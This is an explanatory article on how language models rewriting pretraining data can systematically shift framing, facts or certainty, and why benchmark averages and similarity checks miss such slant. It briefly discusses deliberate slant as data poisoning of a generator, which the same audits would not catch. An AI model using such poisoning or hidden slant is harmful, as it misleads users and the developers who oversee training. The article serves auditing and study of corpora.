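# Systematic slant in pretraining data rewritten by language models

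## How language models rewrite pretraining text, and what counts as slant

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Developers assemble a corpus of up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. For most of the field's history, people wrote this text, and developers collected it largely from the web. Developers now also use a second language model, called the generator, to produce text for the corpus before training starts. The generator rewrites web pages as encyclopedia prose or as questions and answers, or writes new teaching text on a given topic. The model trained on this text is called the student.

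A rewrite never matches its source text exactly. Random differences mostly cancel out over many pages, but the corpus has a slant if many rewrites shift the framing, facts or attitude on some subject in the same direction. A language model with a slant can influence the model trained on its rewrites through every page on that subject, while a newspaper columnist with the same slant influences it only through their own pieces.

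### One page through a rephrasing pipeline

Rephrasing means instructing a language model to rewrite an existing document in another style or format while keeping its information. Maini, Seto and colleagues set the pattern with WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), which they presented in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). The paper prints several web passages with their rewrites, including a food blogger's post about turkey burgers that is a convenient example to follow.

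The post came from C4, a cleaned English web crawl of about 170 billion tokens. Maini and colleagues used C4 as it was, but later builders tend to rank the pages first. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe a corpus from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They scored every page with three classifiers, kept the highest score and sorted the pages into five quality levels. They trained two of the classifiers on ratings of educational value by larger language models, so a model's judgement shapes the corpus before any rewriting begins. They then rewrote only the pages in the lowest and highest levels because they lacked the time and computing power to do the rest.

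WRAP next cuts each page into pieces of about 300 tokens, because rewrites of longer passages tended to lose information. It then gives each piece to the generator with a fixed instruction. The instruction for the style most relevant here is to paraphrase the text "in high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". Other instructions produce text for toddlers or erudite scholars, or questions with answers.

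The generator was Mistral-7B, a small open model already tuned to follow instructions. The blogger had called the seasonings "just GOOD" and professed to "LOVE" tomatoes, but left them off this burger because they sometimes get in the way of other flavors. In the rewrite, the seasonings became "a crucial element that elevates the flavor of the dish", and tomatoes "may overpower other flavors", with no mention that the blogger loves them. The source passage breaks off once the spices go into the turkey, but Mistral-7B continued the recipe, adding cooking times that aren't in the passage: about five minutes a side in the skillet, then two or three under the broiler.

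A script then deletes stray openings such as "Here's a paraphrase". Su and colleagues also discard unfinished outputs and anything shorter than 50 tokens. The remaining rewrites go into the training mix. Maini and colleagues combined raw and rewritten text one to one, so the student trains on both versions of the burger post. They kept the raw text so that the student could handle typos and web clutter, which the rewrites lack. Their largest student, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of such a mixture and learned about three times as fast as one trained on raw C4. The method appeals mostly because of this speed and the shortage of good web text.

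### Writing from a topic instead of a page

Textbook-style generation gives the model much less source material. A prompt in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data and its Impact* (2024) supplies a topic, a subtopic and some keywords, and calls for three to five passages of a college textbook with specific examples such as "critical dates and figures in history". The prompt doesn't specify those dates and figures, so they come from the generator. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) supplies even less, only keywords drawn at random from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most of these corpora. Su and colleagues, by contrast, instructed their generator to preserve facts and concrete details such as numbers, and wrote that their approach does not use the model as a "knowledge bank".

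Microsoft's Phi models made the textbook approach well known. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a small model for writing Python code, on about 6 billion tokens of filtered code from the web and less than 1 billion tokens of textbooks written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They varied the topic and intended audience from prompt to prompt because they expected that a plain request for a textbook would probably produce the same concepts and solutions repeatedly. They withheld some details of how they generated the text as proprietary.

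The next model, phi-1.5, moved from code to common sense and general knowledge. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes roughly 20 billion tokens of new textbook-like text, generated from 20,000 selected topics. The only training data not generated by a model was 6 billion tokens of filtered code, so practically all of phi-1.5's material on science and daily life was model-written. An open counterpart called Cosmopedia followed. According to *BeyondWeb*, a 2025 report from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, Cosmopedia contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral, and its second version has about 27 billion tokens.

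Maini and colleagues chose rephrasing in reaction to the Phi recipe, for two reasons. The first was cost, since a generator that doesn't have to supply knowledge can be small and cheap. The second was what they called data bias. They argued that a developer who relies on a model for information takes on its factual errors and biases, and that one who picks topics with the trained model's tests in mind also creates a "knowledge bias". Rephrasing keeps the information in the original text, so the corpus should keep the natural diversity of the web. In the preprint, they closed by contrasting this with past work that had to find the model's blind spots, "potentially biasing the knowledge contained in the pre-training data distribution".

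The argument is a good one about which subjects and facts enter a corpus. It does not touch the way a rewrite presents a fact that it keeps. And the generator does supply knowledge now and then, as the cooking times show. Another of the printed passages, a jumble of car advertising, contains the fragment "rated 8.4 by The", where the name of the reviewer has dropped out. Mistral-7B completed it as The Car Connection. That may well be right, but it came from the model's own training. (In the question-and-answer version of the same passage the fragment stayed a fragment.)

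Maini and colleagues suggested that generators might correct misconceptions while rephrasing. Students trained only on rewrites scored 44.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, against 34.1% for students trained on the same amount of raw text. If the suggestion is right, the generator would be shifting facts in one direction across many pages, though in a direction most people would welcome. But in their smaller runs, students trained on Wikipedia-style rewrites scored 36.3%, close to the 36.0% for raw text, while those trained on question-and-answer rewrites scored 43.0%. A generator that corrected errors would presumably do so in both styles, so the question-and-answer format probably accounts for most of the gain.

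### How much of the corpus a generator now writes

Rephrasing is now ordinary practice. DatologyAI, which has a commercial interest in it, called it the dominant approach of 2025 and listed Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported heavy use of it or gains from it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard component of training, and their own FinePhrase dataset makes another 486 billion rewritten tokens publicly available. Smaller groups also rephrase. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, took 84 billion tokens of German web text that had scored just below their quality threshold and used the open model Qwen3-8B to rewrite each document as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog, chosen at random. The rewritten text came to 73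 billion tokens.

In Nemotron-CC, the synthetic share (the fraction of tokens written by a generator) is 30%, or 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens. Most of the synthetic text comes from the best pages. The generator, Mistral NeMo 12B, rewrote about 451 billion tokens from these pages using five different prompts, which produced about 1.5 trillion tokens. The corpus can therefore contain a good page's original text and several rewritten versions of it.

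Microsoft went further with phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give the whole recipe:

| Kind of text | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewrites of web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
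| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Language models produced more than half of phi-4's training data, not counting synthetic code. The number of passes over each source, shown in the last column, matters as much as the source's share. Training went over the synthetic text almost fourteen times and the raw web pages about once, so any slant in the synthetic text was repeated far more often than a web page that contradicted it.

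Abdin and colleagues gave another reason for rewriting. They argued that if a fact appears only in web forums, the student model is unlikely to produce it in a chat, because forum posts and chat replies read so differently. Rewriting the fact in the style of a language model makes the student more likely to produce it in a chat. Users are therefore most likely to see the rewritten version, including any changes the generator made.

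They kept some human text because models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more. One 13-billion-parameter test model scored 14.8 points lower than the earlier phi-3 on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. The gap was still 7.7 points when rewritten web pages made up half the training mixture.

### Slant as a number

Telling slant from ordinary error takes a measurement on each pair of texts. Let s(x) be a score for some attitude in a text x. It could be approval of whatever technology the text discusses, from −1 for hostile to +1 for favorable, as judged by human raters or a classifier. For each source text and its rewrite, take the difference:

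d = s(rewrite) − s(source)

For a document on subject k, the shift is d = bₖ + e, where bₖ is the average shift on that subject and e is a random error with a mean of zero. A generator has a slant on subject k if bₖ differs from zero, and it has no slant if bₖ is at or near zero for every subject.

A slant much smaller than the random errors can still show up in an average over many pages, because averaging shrinks the errors but not the slant. Suppose e has a standard deviation of 0.5 and bₖ is 0.05. The shift on a single page is then a tenth of the typical noise, too small to notice by reading a few pairs side by side. But the standard error of an average over n pages is 0.5/√n. With 10,000 pages on the subject, that is 0.005, so the shift is ten standard errors from zero. Corpora of hundreds of billions of tokens contain that many pages on a lot of subjects.

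Averaging over the whole corpus is another matter. Take 1,000 pages on nuclear power and 1,000 on wind farms, and suppose the generator makes the nuclear pages more favorable by 0.2 on average and the wind pages less favorable by 0.2. The mean of d over all 2,000 pages is

½ × 0.2 + ½ × (−0.2) = 0

The corpus has moved toward one technology and away from the other, but the overall average has not changed. This can happen even when the two subjects have different numbers of pages. For example, 3,000 pages with a shift of +0.1 offset 1,000 pages with a shift of −0.3. In general, the corpus-wide mean shift is the sum of wₖbₖ, where wₖ is each subject's share of the pages and bₖ is its average shift. That sum can be zero even when every bₖ is nonzero.

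This definition measures movement away from the source, not truth, so a generator that corrected the same mistake on a thousand pages would count as having a slant. The result also depends on how subjects are grouped. The slant in the example disappears if nuclear power and wind farms are both filed under energy. The choice of s matters too, because a classifier that scores formal language as disapproval would register a shift in every Wikipedia-style rewrite of a blog.

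Slant is harder to judge in generated textbook-style text, because there is no source text to compare it with. An auditor can only compare the generated texts with human texts on the same subject, and must first decide which human texts make a fair baseline. People who disagree about the subject will tend to disagree about the baseline too.

### Framing, facts and attitudes

Slant can appear in different parts of a text. Here is an invented local news sentence: "In March the council closed the Hill Street clinic, which saw fewer than 40 patients a week; many residents objected." Three rewrites each change it in a different way.

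- Framing: "Over the objections of many residents, the council in March closed the Hill Street clinic, which saw fewer than 40 patients a week."
- Facts: "In March the council closed the Hill Street clinic, which saw fewer than 40 patients a week; a few residents objected."
- Attitude: "In March the council sensibly closed the Hill Street clinic, which saw fewer than 40 patients a week; many residents objected."

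The framing example puts the objectors first but keeps every fact, so checking each claim against the source would reveal no errors. The factual change alters two words. The last rewrite adds a judgment that the original writer never made.

WRAP's printed examples include small, real changes made in rewriting. One source text, a notice about a survey on stress at work, promises that all answers "will be saved anonymously". In the Wikipedia-style rewrite, the responses "will be kept confidential". This changes a fact, because an anonymous survey does not record who gave which answer, while a confidential one may record it and promise to keep it private. The question-and-answer rewrite kept the word "anonymously". The lost love of tomatoes is a change of attitude rather than of fact.

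One altered notice is an error, not slant. It would be slant if a generator regularly turned anonymous surveys into confidential ones, or put the objectors first in every story about a public closure. Showing this would take many pairs of source and rewrite.

### Where a slant can come from

One source of slant is the generator's tendency to produce common answers. Gunasekar and colleagues attribute the sameness of generated textbooks to language models following the most probable paths given their training data. They were worried about dull exercises, but a model that defaults to the most common solution to a coding problem may also default to the most common account of a historical dispute. DatologyAI says more generally that textbook-style methods inherit the generator's biases along with its knowledge.

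Sampling a model repeatedly does not remove its systematic slant. Many of the human-written questions that Abdin and colleagues collected for phi-4 lacked accurate solutions, so they substituted generated answers. To improve accuracy, they generated several answers to a question and took a majority vote. In the notation above, voting reduces e but does not change bₖ. When a generator gives the same wrong answer most of the time, voting selects that answer.

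The wording of the prompt can also produce a slant, even when the generator has none. An instruction to write like Wikipedia nearly rules out the first person and also removes a blogger's enthusiasm. One of the Nemotron-CC prompts tells the generator to extract knowledge and disregard uninformative content, so what counts as uninformative depends on the generator. Gold and colleagues note that their rewrites were shorter because the prompt was compressive, and that the missing material was probably repetitive, colloquial or non-educational. For most subjects that is no loss. But if people who write colloquially about a benefits system hold different views of it from people who write educational pages, a prompt that trims colloquial text shifts the corpus toward the second group's views, even if nobody intends it.

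Slant is sometimes deliberate. Maini and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that synthetic data allows "baking in desirable attributes such as fairness, bias, and style" by changing the training text rather than the training algorithm, and they present this as a way to align models with human values. A developer with a political or commercial aim could use the same method, as could an intruder who tampers with the generator. Deliberately altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves is called data poisoning.

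Deliberate slant enters through the same routes as accidental slant, which are the prompt, the generator and the choice of pages, and the two can look identical in the finished text. An investigator can find out whether the prompt or the generator causes the slant by rerunning the pipeline, first changing only the generator and then changing only the prompt. To find out whether anyone intended the slant, the investigator would need the developer's records.

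## What corpus builders check, and why an average can hide a slant

Builders of synthetic corpora mostly judge their text by how well a model performs after training on it. They generate a batch with each candidate prompt or generator, train a small model on each batch, score the models on standard tests and keep the prompt or generator with the highest average. This aggregate quality check produces one score for billions of words. Some builders also compare rewrites with their sources, but they tend to report those results as averages too.

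### Choosing a generator by test scores

Niklaus and colleagues published their prompts, scores and audits along with the FinePhrase data, so readers can examine the process closely. The dataset contains 1.35 billion samples of about 360 tokens each. SmolLM2, an open model with only 1.7 billion parameters, wrote all of them by turning web pages into math problems, FAQs, tables and tutorials.

They chose these formats and this generator by training students with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half raw, and averaging their scores on 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense, arithmetic and questions about tables. Students trained on DCLM, a well-regarded raw web corpus, averaged 13.77 on a 100-point scale. Using a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to rewrite text as math problems raised the average to 15.31, while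 using it to write Wikipedia-style paraphrases lowered the average to 13.14. Of six generator families, SmolLM2 gave the highest average, 16.55, and Qwen 3 the lowest, 14.49.

SmolLM2 was also the least accurate of the six. In 10,000 outputs from the math prompt, only 57.3% of its equations were correct, against 78.9% for Qwen 3, and 23% of its supposed math problems contained no digits. Models trained on its output still did about as well as those trained on Qwen 3's on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety in the training text matters more than following the format strictly. They may be right, but when a selection procedure favors a generator that gets more than 40% of its equations wrong, there is little assurance that it would catch subtler faults.

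DatologyAI used a similar procedure for its synthetic corpus, BeyondWeb, measuring average accuracy on 14 benchmarks. It tried four generators, each from a different developer, and the student models trained on their output scored between 48.9% and 49.9%. It concluded that "most rephrasers are fine", which seems fair for test scores. But the four generators could treat a contested subject quite differently and still produce students with nearly the same score.

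A rough calculation shows how little a slant on one subject could move such an average. Suppose one question in a thousand on MMLU Redux, a general knowledge test, concerns the subject, and the slant makes the student miss every one of those questions. With 12 benchmarks, the average falls by

100 × 1/1,000 × 1/12 ≈ 0.008 points

When Niklaus and colleagues retrained the same student models with different random seeds, the students' average scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.49 points, roughly 20 to 60 times as much. A slant can also leave a student's score unchanged. A student that gives the correct date for the council's closure of the Hill Street clinic gets the mark whether or not it would also call the closure sensible.

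### Template collapse

Niklaus and colleagues examined the generated text to find out why models trained on Qwen 3's outputs did worse than those trained on SmolLM2's, even though Qwen 3 followed the math prompt better. In a first sample of 1,000 outputs from each, every Qwen 3 output had a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. They then compared the first ten characters of 10,000 outputs from each of the six model families. Of Qwen 3's outputs, 7,619 began with "Problem:", and there were only 40 different openings in all, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. They call this template collapse, meaning that a generator becomes so consistent that the student model learns little new from its outputs.

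Rigid formatting is a shaky explanation of the scores. The prompt told the generator to output only the problem and solution, so "Problem:" is an obvious way to begin. Falcon 3 had only 476 different openings but produced the second-best students, while Gemma 3 had 1,857 and produced worse ones. The reported correlation between rigid formatting and student scores is weak, at −0.29.

In the template audit, each Qwen 3 output looks fine on its own, and arguably better than SmolLM2's. The fault only appears when someone counts the same feature across thousands of outputs. The same is true of a slant, since one rewrite that puts the objectors first is unremarkable, but 7,619 out of 10,000 would be a finding. A script can count opening characters without knowing what the text is about, but to count how often rewrites favor one side of a dispute, an auditor has to choose the dispute first. The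 template audit covered one of the four prompts and didn't look at opinions or framing.

They also checked for leaked test questions by searching for ten-word sequences shared with the benchmarks. The four rewritten formats averaged 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the raw source. This check helps prevent leaked questions from inflating benchmark scores, but it doesn't measure slant.

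### The same subjects with different framing

The FinePhrase ethics statement says that its builders did not filter for or against any topic, and that the content distribution "remains consistent with the distribution of FineWeb", the web corpus they rewrote. This is reasonable as a claim about topics, because every sample starts from a web page. If one page in a thousand is about nuclear power, about one rewrite in a thousand should be too.

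Framing is a separate matter. The mix of texts in a corpus can be split into two factors:

p(subject, framing) = p(subject) × p(framing | subject)

Starting from a source page keeps the mix of subjects roughly fixed. The generator can still change how each page presents its subject through what it puts first, which details it drops and which adjectives it uses. A corpus could cover the same subjects as FineWeb in the same proportions and still be more favorable to nuclear power on every page that discusses it.

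Four of the printed FinePhrase samples show this on a small scale. They all come from one web page about Paul Revere Williams, a Black architect who designed houses for film stars in Los Angeles. The FAQ version mentions that many of the houses stood in white neighborhoods closed to people of color, and the tutorial version mentions the racism Williams faced. The math version, which contains no math problem, calls Williams a pioneer and gives the number of buildings. The table version is a list of celebrity clients. A count by subject would treat all four alike, but someone who read only the last two would learn nothing about discrimination except that Williams was the first Black member of the architects' institute.

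One page is weak evidence, and any table of clients would leave things out. But Niklaus and colleagues found that, of the four FinePhrase formats, tables produced the best student models. If table rewrites regularly dropped the hardships from biographies, the choice of format would create a slant even if the generator had none of its own.

Even the first factor needs checking. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) sorted 500 web texts into eight clusters by meaning and checked whether each paraphrase fell in the same cluster as its source. With OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, only 42.2% did. After they trained the generator to stay close to its source, 99.2% did. Their prompts and generator differ from those used for FinePhrase, so the low figure doesn't apply directly to it, but it does show that a small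 generator can still stray far from the meaning of a source page it has been given.

### Validation loss

Another common measure is validation loss, which is how badly a model predicts text held back from training. For N test tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

where p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues compared more than 1,000 models this way, using human-written text from 14 English collections and Wikipedia articles.

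They found that models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on raw web text. But models trained on a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds raw text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast on large training budgets, and the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Training only on textbook-style text gave a notably higher loss, and in smaller runs the best share of it was often under 5%. Using a 70-billion-parameter generator instead of an 8-billion-parameter one brought no improvement.

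Validation loss could in principle reveal a slant, which most benchmarks cannot. A student model trained only on favorable rewrites about nuclear power should predict a hostile human article less well. But averaging again hides the effect. If one test token in 100,000 expresses an attitude to nuclear power, and the slant raises the loss on each of those tokens by 1, the average loss rises by 0.00001. Kang and colleagues fitted curves that predicted the loss of larger training runs with an average error of 0.41%, which they rightly regard as precise. On a loss of 3, that error is about 0.012, more than a thousand times the effect of the slant.

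The higher loss from textbook-style data is not evidence of slant either, because unfamiliar vocabulary or a narrow range of styles would also produce it. Kang and colleagues warn that synthetic data can inherit and amplify a generator's biases, and say that auditing generators and their output for fairness is "crucial but was outside this study's scope". They also note that they did no in-depth human evaluation of safety.

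### Checks against the source

Some pipelines compare rewrites with their sources. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, describes a step called fidelity verification, in which the builders compare the "semantic alignment" of each rephrased passage with the original before training. The report gives no threshold, rejection rate or results for this check. Its evidence for rephrasing comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. An early version of the model scored 23.76% after ten passes over raw encyclopedia text and 28.94% after one pass over ten different rephrasings. The report lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the open problems.

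Moonshot's prompts ask for rewrites in varied styles and "from different perspectives". This might widen the range of framings on a subject, which would work against a slant, but it might also add viewpoints that the source never took. The effect depends on which perspectives the generator tends to choose, and Moonshot's report does not discuss them. When Moonshot announced the later model Kimi K3, it promised a technical report but had not disclosed its training datasets or methods, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

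Builders usually measure semantic alignment with embeddings. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists indicates how close the texts are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), Nguyen, Li and colleagues computed this for 1,000 documents and their rewrites. The average was high, though lower than for Wikipedia-style paraphrases. They acknowledge that some rewrites changed the content significantly and that the generator may have added new knowledge.

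A rewrite can score high on similarity to its original and still lose facts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports on 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 versions of commercial and open models. The rewrites stayed close to their originals by embedding similarity but lost some of the numbers and capitalized terms, and the share lost varied by model version. Corpus builders use the same similarity measure, though these rewrites were not pretraining data.

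Yu and Xiong ran a more demanding check, using a classifier to judge whether each question and answer generated from 1,000 documents agreed with its source. With ordinary prompting, 57.0% of OLMo2-1B-Instruct's outputs had incorrect or unsupported answers, and about another 8% had off-topic questions. Training the generator with a reward for faithfulness, an idea from their earlier *RePro* (2025), raised the faithful share from 34.8% to 96.1%.

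In their benchmarks, small student models trained only on repeated raw text averaged 46.8% across nine tests. Adding text from the untrained generator raised the average to 48.5%, even though its answers were mostly unfaithful, so a builder watching the average would have counted it a success. The full method reached 50.3%, but removing only the faithfulness reward lowered that by nearly two points. Even builders who care only about scores therefore have a reason to care about faithfulness. But the reward checks whether an answer is correct and the source supports it, so a slanted selection of correct, supported answers would pass.

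Unlike the shift d defined earlier, a similarity score also measures only distance, not direction, so a rewrite that praises the council and one that criticizes it can score the same. A minimum score will remove rewrites that stray far from the source, but it won't remove a small shift that always goes the same way, or certainty inflation, where a rewrite turns a hedged statement into a firm one.

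Builders can also miss much cruder problems until late. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied five rephrasing prompts to web pages of medium-high quality and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also translated web pages from nine languages into English and rephrased the ones that its quality classifiers rated highly. The developers found only after training had begun that some of the high-scoring translations were advertisements and everyday chat. Anyone reading those documents would have noticed the problem, but a slightly warmer tone about one technology is much harder to spot.

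### A slant in a billion documents

Suppose a corpus has a billion rewritten documents, 0.1% of them (one million) are about nuclear power, and the generator makes a fifth of these more favorable to nuclear power than their sources. That gives 200,000 shifted documents, or 72 million tokens at the FinePhrase average of 360 tokens per document.

An auditor who draws 10,000 documents at random can expect about ten on nuclear power, two of them shifted. The sample has about a one in seven chance of containing no shifted documents. If it does contain two, the auditor sees them as mildly positive pages about nuclear power among thousands on other subjects, and they don't look odd without the source pages for comparison.

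Scoring every document against its source doesn't help much if the builder only looks at the average. Say the usual similarity is 0.95 and the shifted documents score 0.90. The corpus average falls by

(200,000 / 1,000,000,000) × 0.05 = 0.00001

which takes it from 0.95 to 0.94999. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, an average over 10,000 random documents has a standard error of 0.0005, fifty times the size of the drop. Scoring all billion documents nearly eliminates that sampling error, but the builder still doesn't know what the average would have been without the slant. Any small change to the prompt could move it by more than 0.00001.

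The drop to 0.90 is also a generous assumption. Adding the word "sensibly" to a news story may leave its similarity score almost unchanged.

The slant is not diluted in this way for the student, because one in five of the rewrites it trains on about nuclear power is shifted, whether the corpus has a million documents or a billion. If the auditor had drawn 10,000 documents on nuclear power alone, about 2,000 would have been shifted and the average similarity would have been lower by 0.01, which is twenty standard errors. A modest audit can therefore find the change if the auditor thinks to check nuclear power and has a comparison subject to show what ordinary rewriting does.

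The calculation depends on the slant being narrow. If the generator treated 500 subjects of this size in the same way, it would shift a tenth of all documents and lower the average by 0.005. A builder could measure that drop, but would probably attribute it to the normal effects of paraphrasing.

### The builders' reply

Builders answer this worry by saying that a rewrite is anchored to a source and that student models also train on raw text. Anchoring was one reason Maini and colleagues preferred rephrasing to the Phi recipe. Niklaus and colleagues cite both points in their ethics statement, mainly in response to concerns about models that train only on model output.

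Anchoring each rewrite to a source page limits what the generator can change. The sources determine which subjects the corpus covers, and a page that opposes nuclear power is unlikely to come out in favor of it. How closely the output follows the source depends on the prompt and the generator. One of the Nemotron-CC prompts forbids adding or altering details. The FinePhrase FAQ prompt instructs the generator to "extract or infer" the questions a reader would have, and then to answer them. One printed sample, about heart monitors, asks whether insurance covers the devices and answers that some plans do, which a generator could easily supply from general knowledge. Yu and Xiong, who did more than most to keep their generator to its source, still say that this "does not fully eliminate" the risks of model-written text.

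Mixing in raw text reduces a slant in proportion. Let qₖ be the synthetic share of the tokens on subject k, and bₖ the generator's average shift on that subject. Raw pages have no shift by definition, so the average shift in what the student reads is

qₖ × bₖ

If rewriting shifts the synthetic text by 0.2, the corpus average shifts by 0.06 when 30% of the corpus is synthetic and by 0.14 when 70% is. Builders choose the synthetic share for reasons other than slant. Kang and colleagues found that a share of about 30% gave the best validation loss, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest benchmark averages with 60% to 80%. Neither group measured how the share affects attitudes.

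The share of rewritten text on a particular subject can also differ a great deal from the share in the whole corpus. In the main FinePhrase comparisons, the rewrites came from FineWeb generally, but the raw half of the mixture came only from pages that a classifier had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. If people discuss some subject mostly in forums and personal blogs, few of those pages will qualify for the raw half. The student's training text on that subject will be almost entirely rewritten, even though half of its training tokens overall are raw.

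Anchoring makes slant easier to check because every rewrite has a source to compare it with. FinePhrase is public, and its printed samples identify the Common Crawl files they came from, so outside researchers could pick a subject, pair the rewrites with the original pages and measure the shift directly.

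## Comparisons of texts with their rewrites

Comparing each rewrite with its own source can reveal a shift that a corpus average would hide. Most published comparisons come from research on writing assistants and news summaries, not pretraining, but the task is similar because a model gets a text and an instruction to rework it. These studies consistently show that models change more than the wording, but findings on the direction of the change are much less consistent and vary with the model, the kind of text and what the researchers chose to measure.

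### Certainty

The best evidence that rewriting shifts texts in one direction concerns how certain they sound. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from chest X-ray reports. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible cause of extra space behind the breastbone. The open model Qwen3-8B dropped the uncertainty in its paraphrase and gave the disease as the cause.

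They measure the shift d defined earlier, using how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the score. Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which d is not zero. It includes both pairs that became more certain and pairs that became less certain, and only an imbalance between these two groups indicates a slant. A generator that raised certainty in 30% of pairs and lowered it by similar amounts in another 30% would have a distortion of 60% but no slant.

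Older classifiers scored each text alone and gave nearly all of them high marks, so Belem and colleagues estimated d by comparing each text directly with its rewrite. An OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, judged the two as Text A and Text B, without being told which was the original, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They then repeated the comparison with the order swapped. If both answers favored the same text, they kept the milder one. If the answers contradicted each other, they counted the pair as a tie.

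To check the judge, they collected ratings of 240 of the pairs from 129 people. The raters disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.25. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore good enough for averages over hundreds of pairs, but not for individual pairs. Random mistakes by the judge would inflate the total distortion but pull the ratio of rises to falls toward one, so the ratios are more reliable than the totals. A general tendency to rate model-written prose as more confident would be a worse problem, because it would create an imbalance where none existed.

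The test set had 397 scientific findings and 800 X-ray sentences, half of them chosen because they contained a marker of certainty or doubt. The models either paraphrased each sentence or restyled it, turning findings into New York Times reporting and X-ray sentences into plain language for a patient. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed the certainty, and how many raised it for each one that lowered it.

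| Model | Findings, paraphrase | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrase | X-rays, simplified | Rises per fall, findings | Rises per fall, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
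| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 was an exception. It changed certainty more often than any other model in both kinds of paraphrase, but it raised and lowered the certainty of the findings about equally often, and it lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

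A model that merely pulled every text toward a middling level of confidence would still produce some imbalance, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of tentative and confident sources. On scientific findings, every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences, while the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Claude and Gemini also raised the certainty of about a fifth of the confident sentences, so a pull toward the middle explains only part of the pattern. On a subject where honest writers mostly hedge, that pull alone would still make the corpus more confident than it should be.

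The news rewrites changed certainty most. Claude and Gemini tended to open with phrases like "Scientists have" and to choose stronger verbs such as "discovered". Human journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in only 23.9% of cases, but this isn't a controlled comparison because the journalists had other aims and more context.

When Belem and colleagues switched to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20% across models, so random sampling did not cause the distortion. Most of the additional changes were toward greater certainty. Confident wording seems to be the default, and random sampling makes it slightly less common.

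Telling the models to preserve meaning and avoid unsupported content reduced the number of changes but not the imbalance between increases and decreases in certainty. Adding an explicit instruction not to shift certainty brought the two roughly into balance. With all three instructions, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrased findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. In the notation used earlier, the prompt brought the average shift b close to zero but left the random error e large, so it works well for building a corpus but poorly for a doctor reading a single report.

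Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for the much smaller Haiku, but gpt-5.4 did slightly worse than gpt-5.4-nano. Repeated paraphrasing made the X-ray results worse. When each model paraphrased its own output five times, Claude Haiku's share of X-ray sentences with raised certainty rose from 20% to 40%. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first pass.

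A further test used 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to what pretraining pipelines do, since they rewrite passages rather than single sentences. The models distorted a smaller share of claims, 15% to 25%, but the distortions were much more lopsided, with 3.1 to 11.3 rises for every fall. These figures need more caution because the tasks included summarizing, and Belem and colleagues have not yet validated the judge for longer texts against human judgments.

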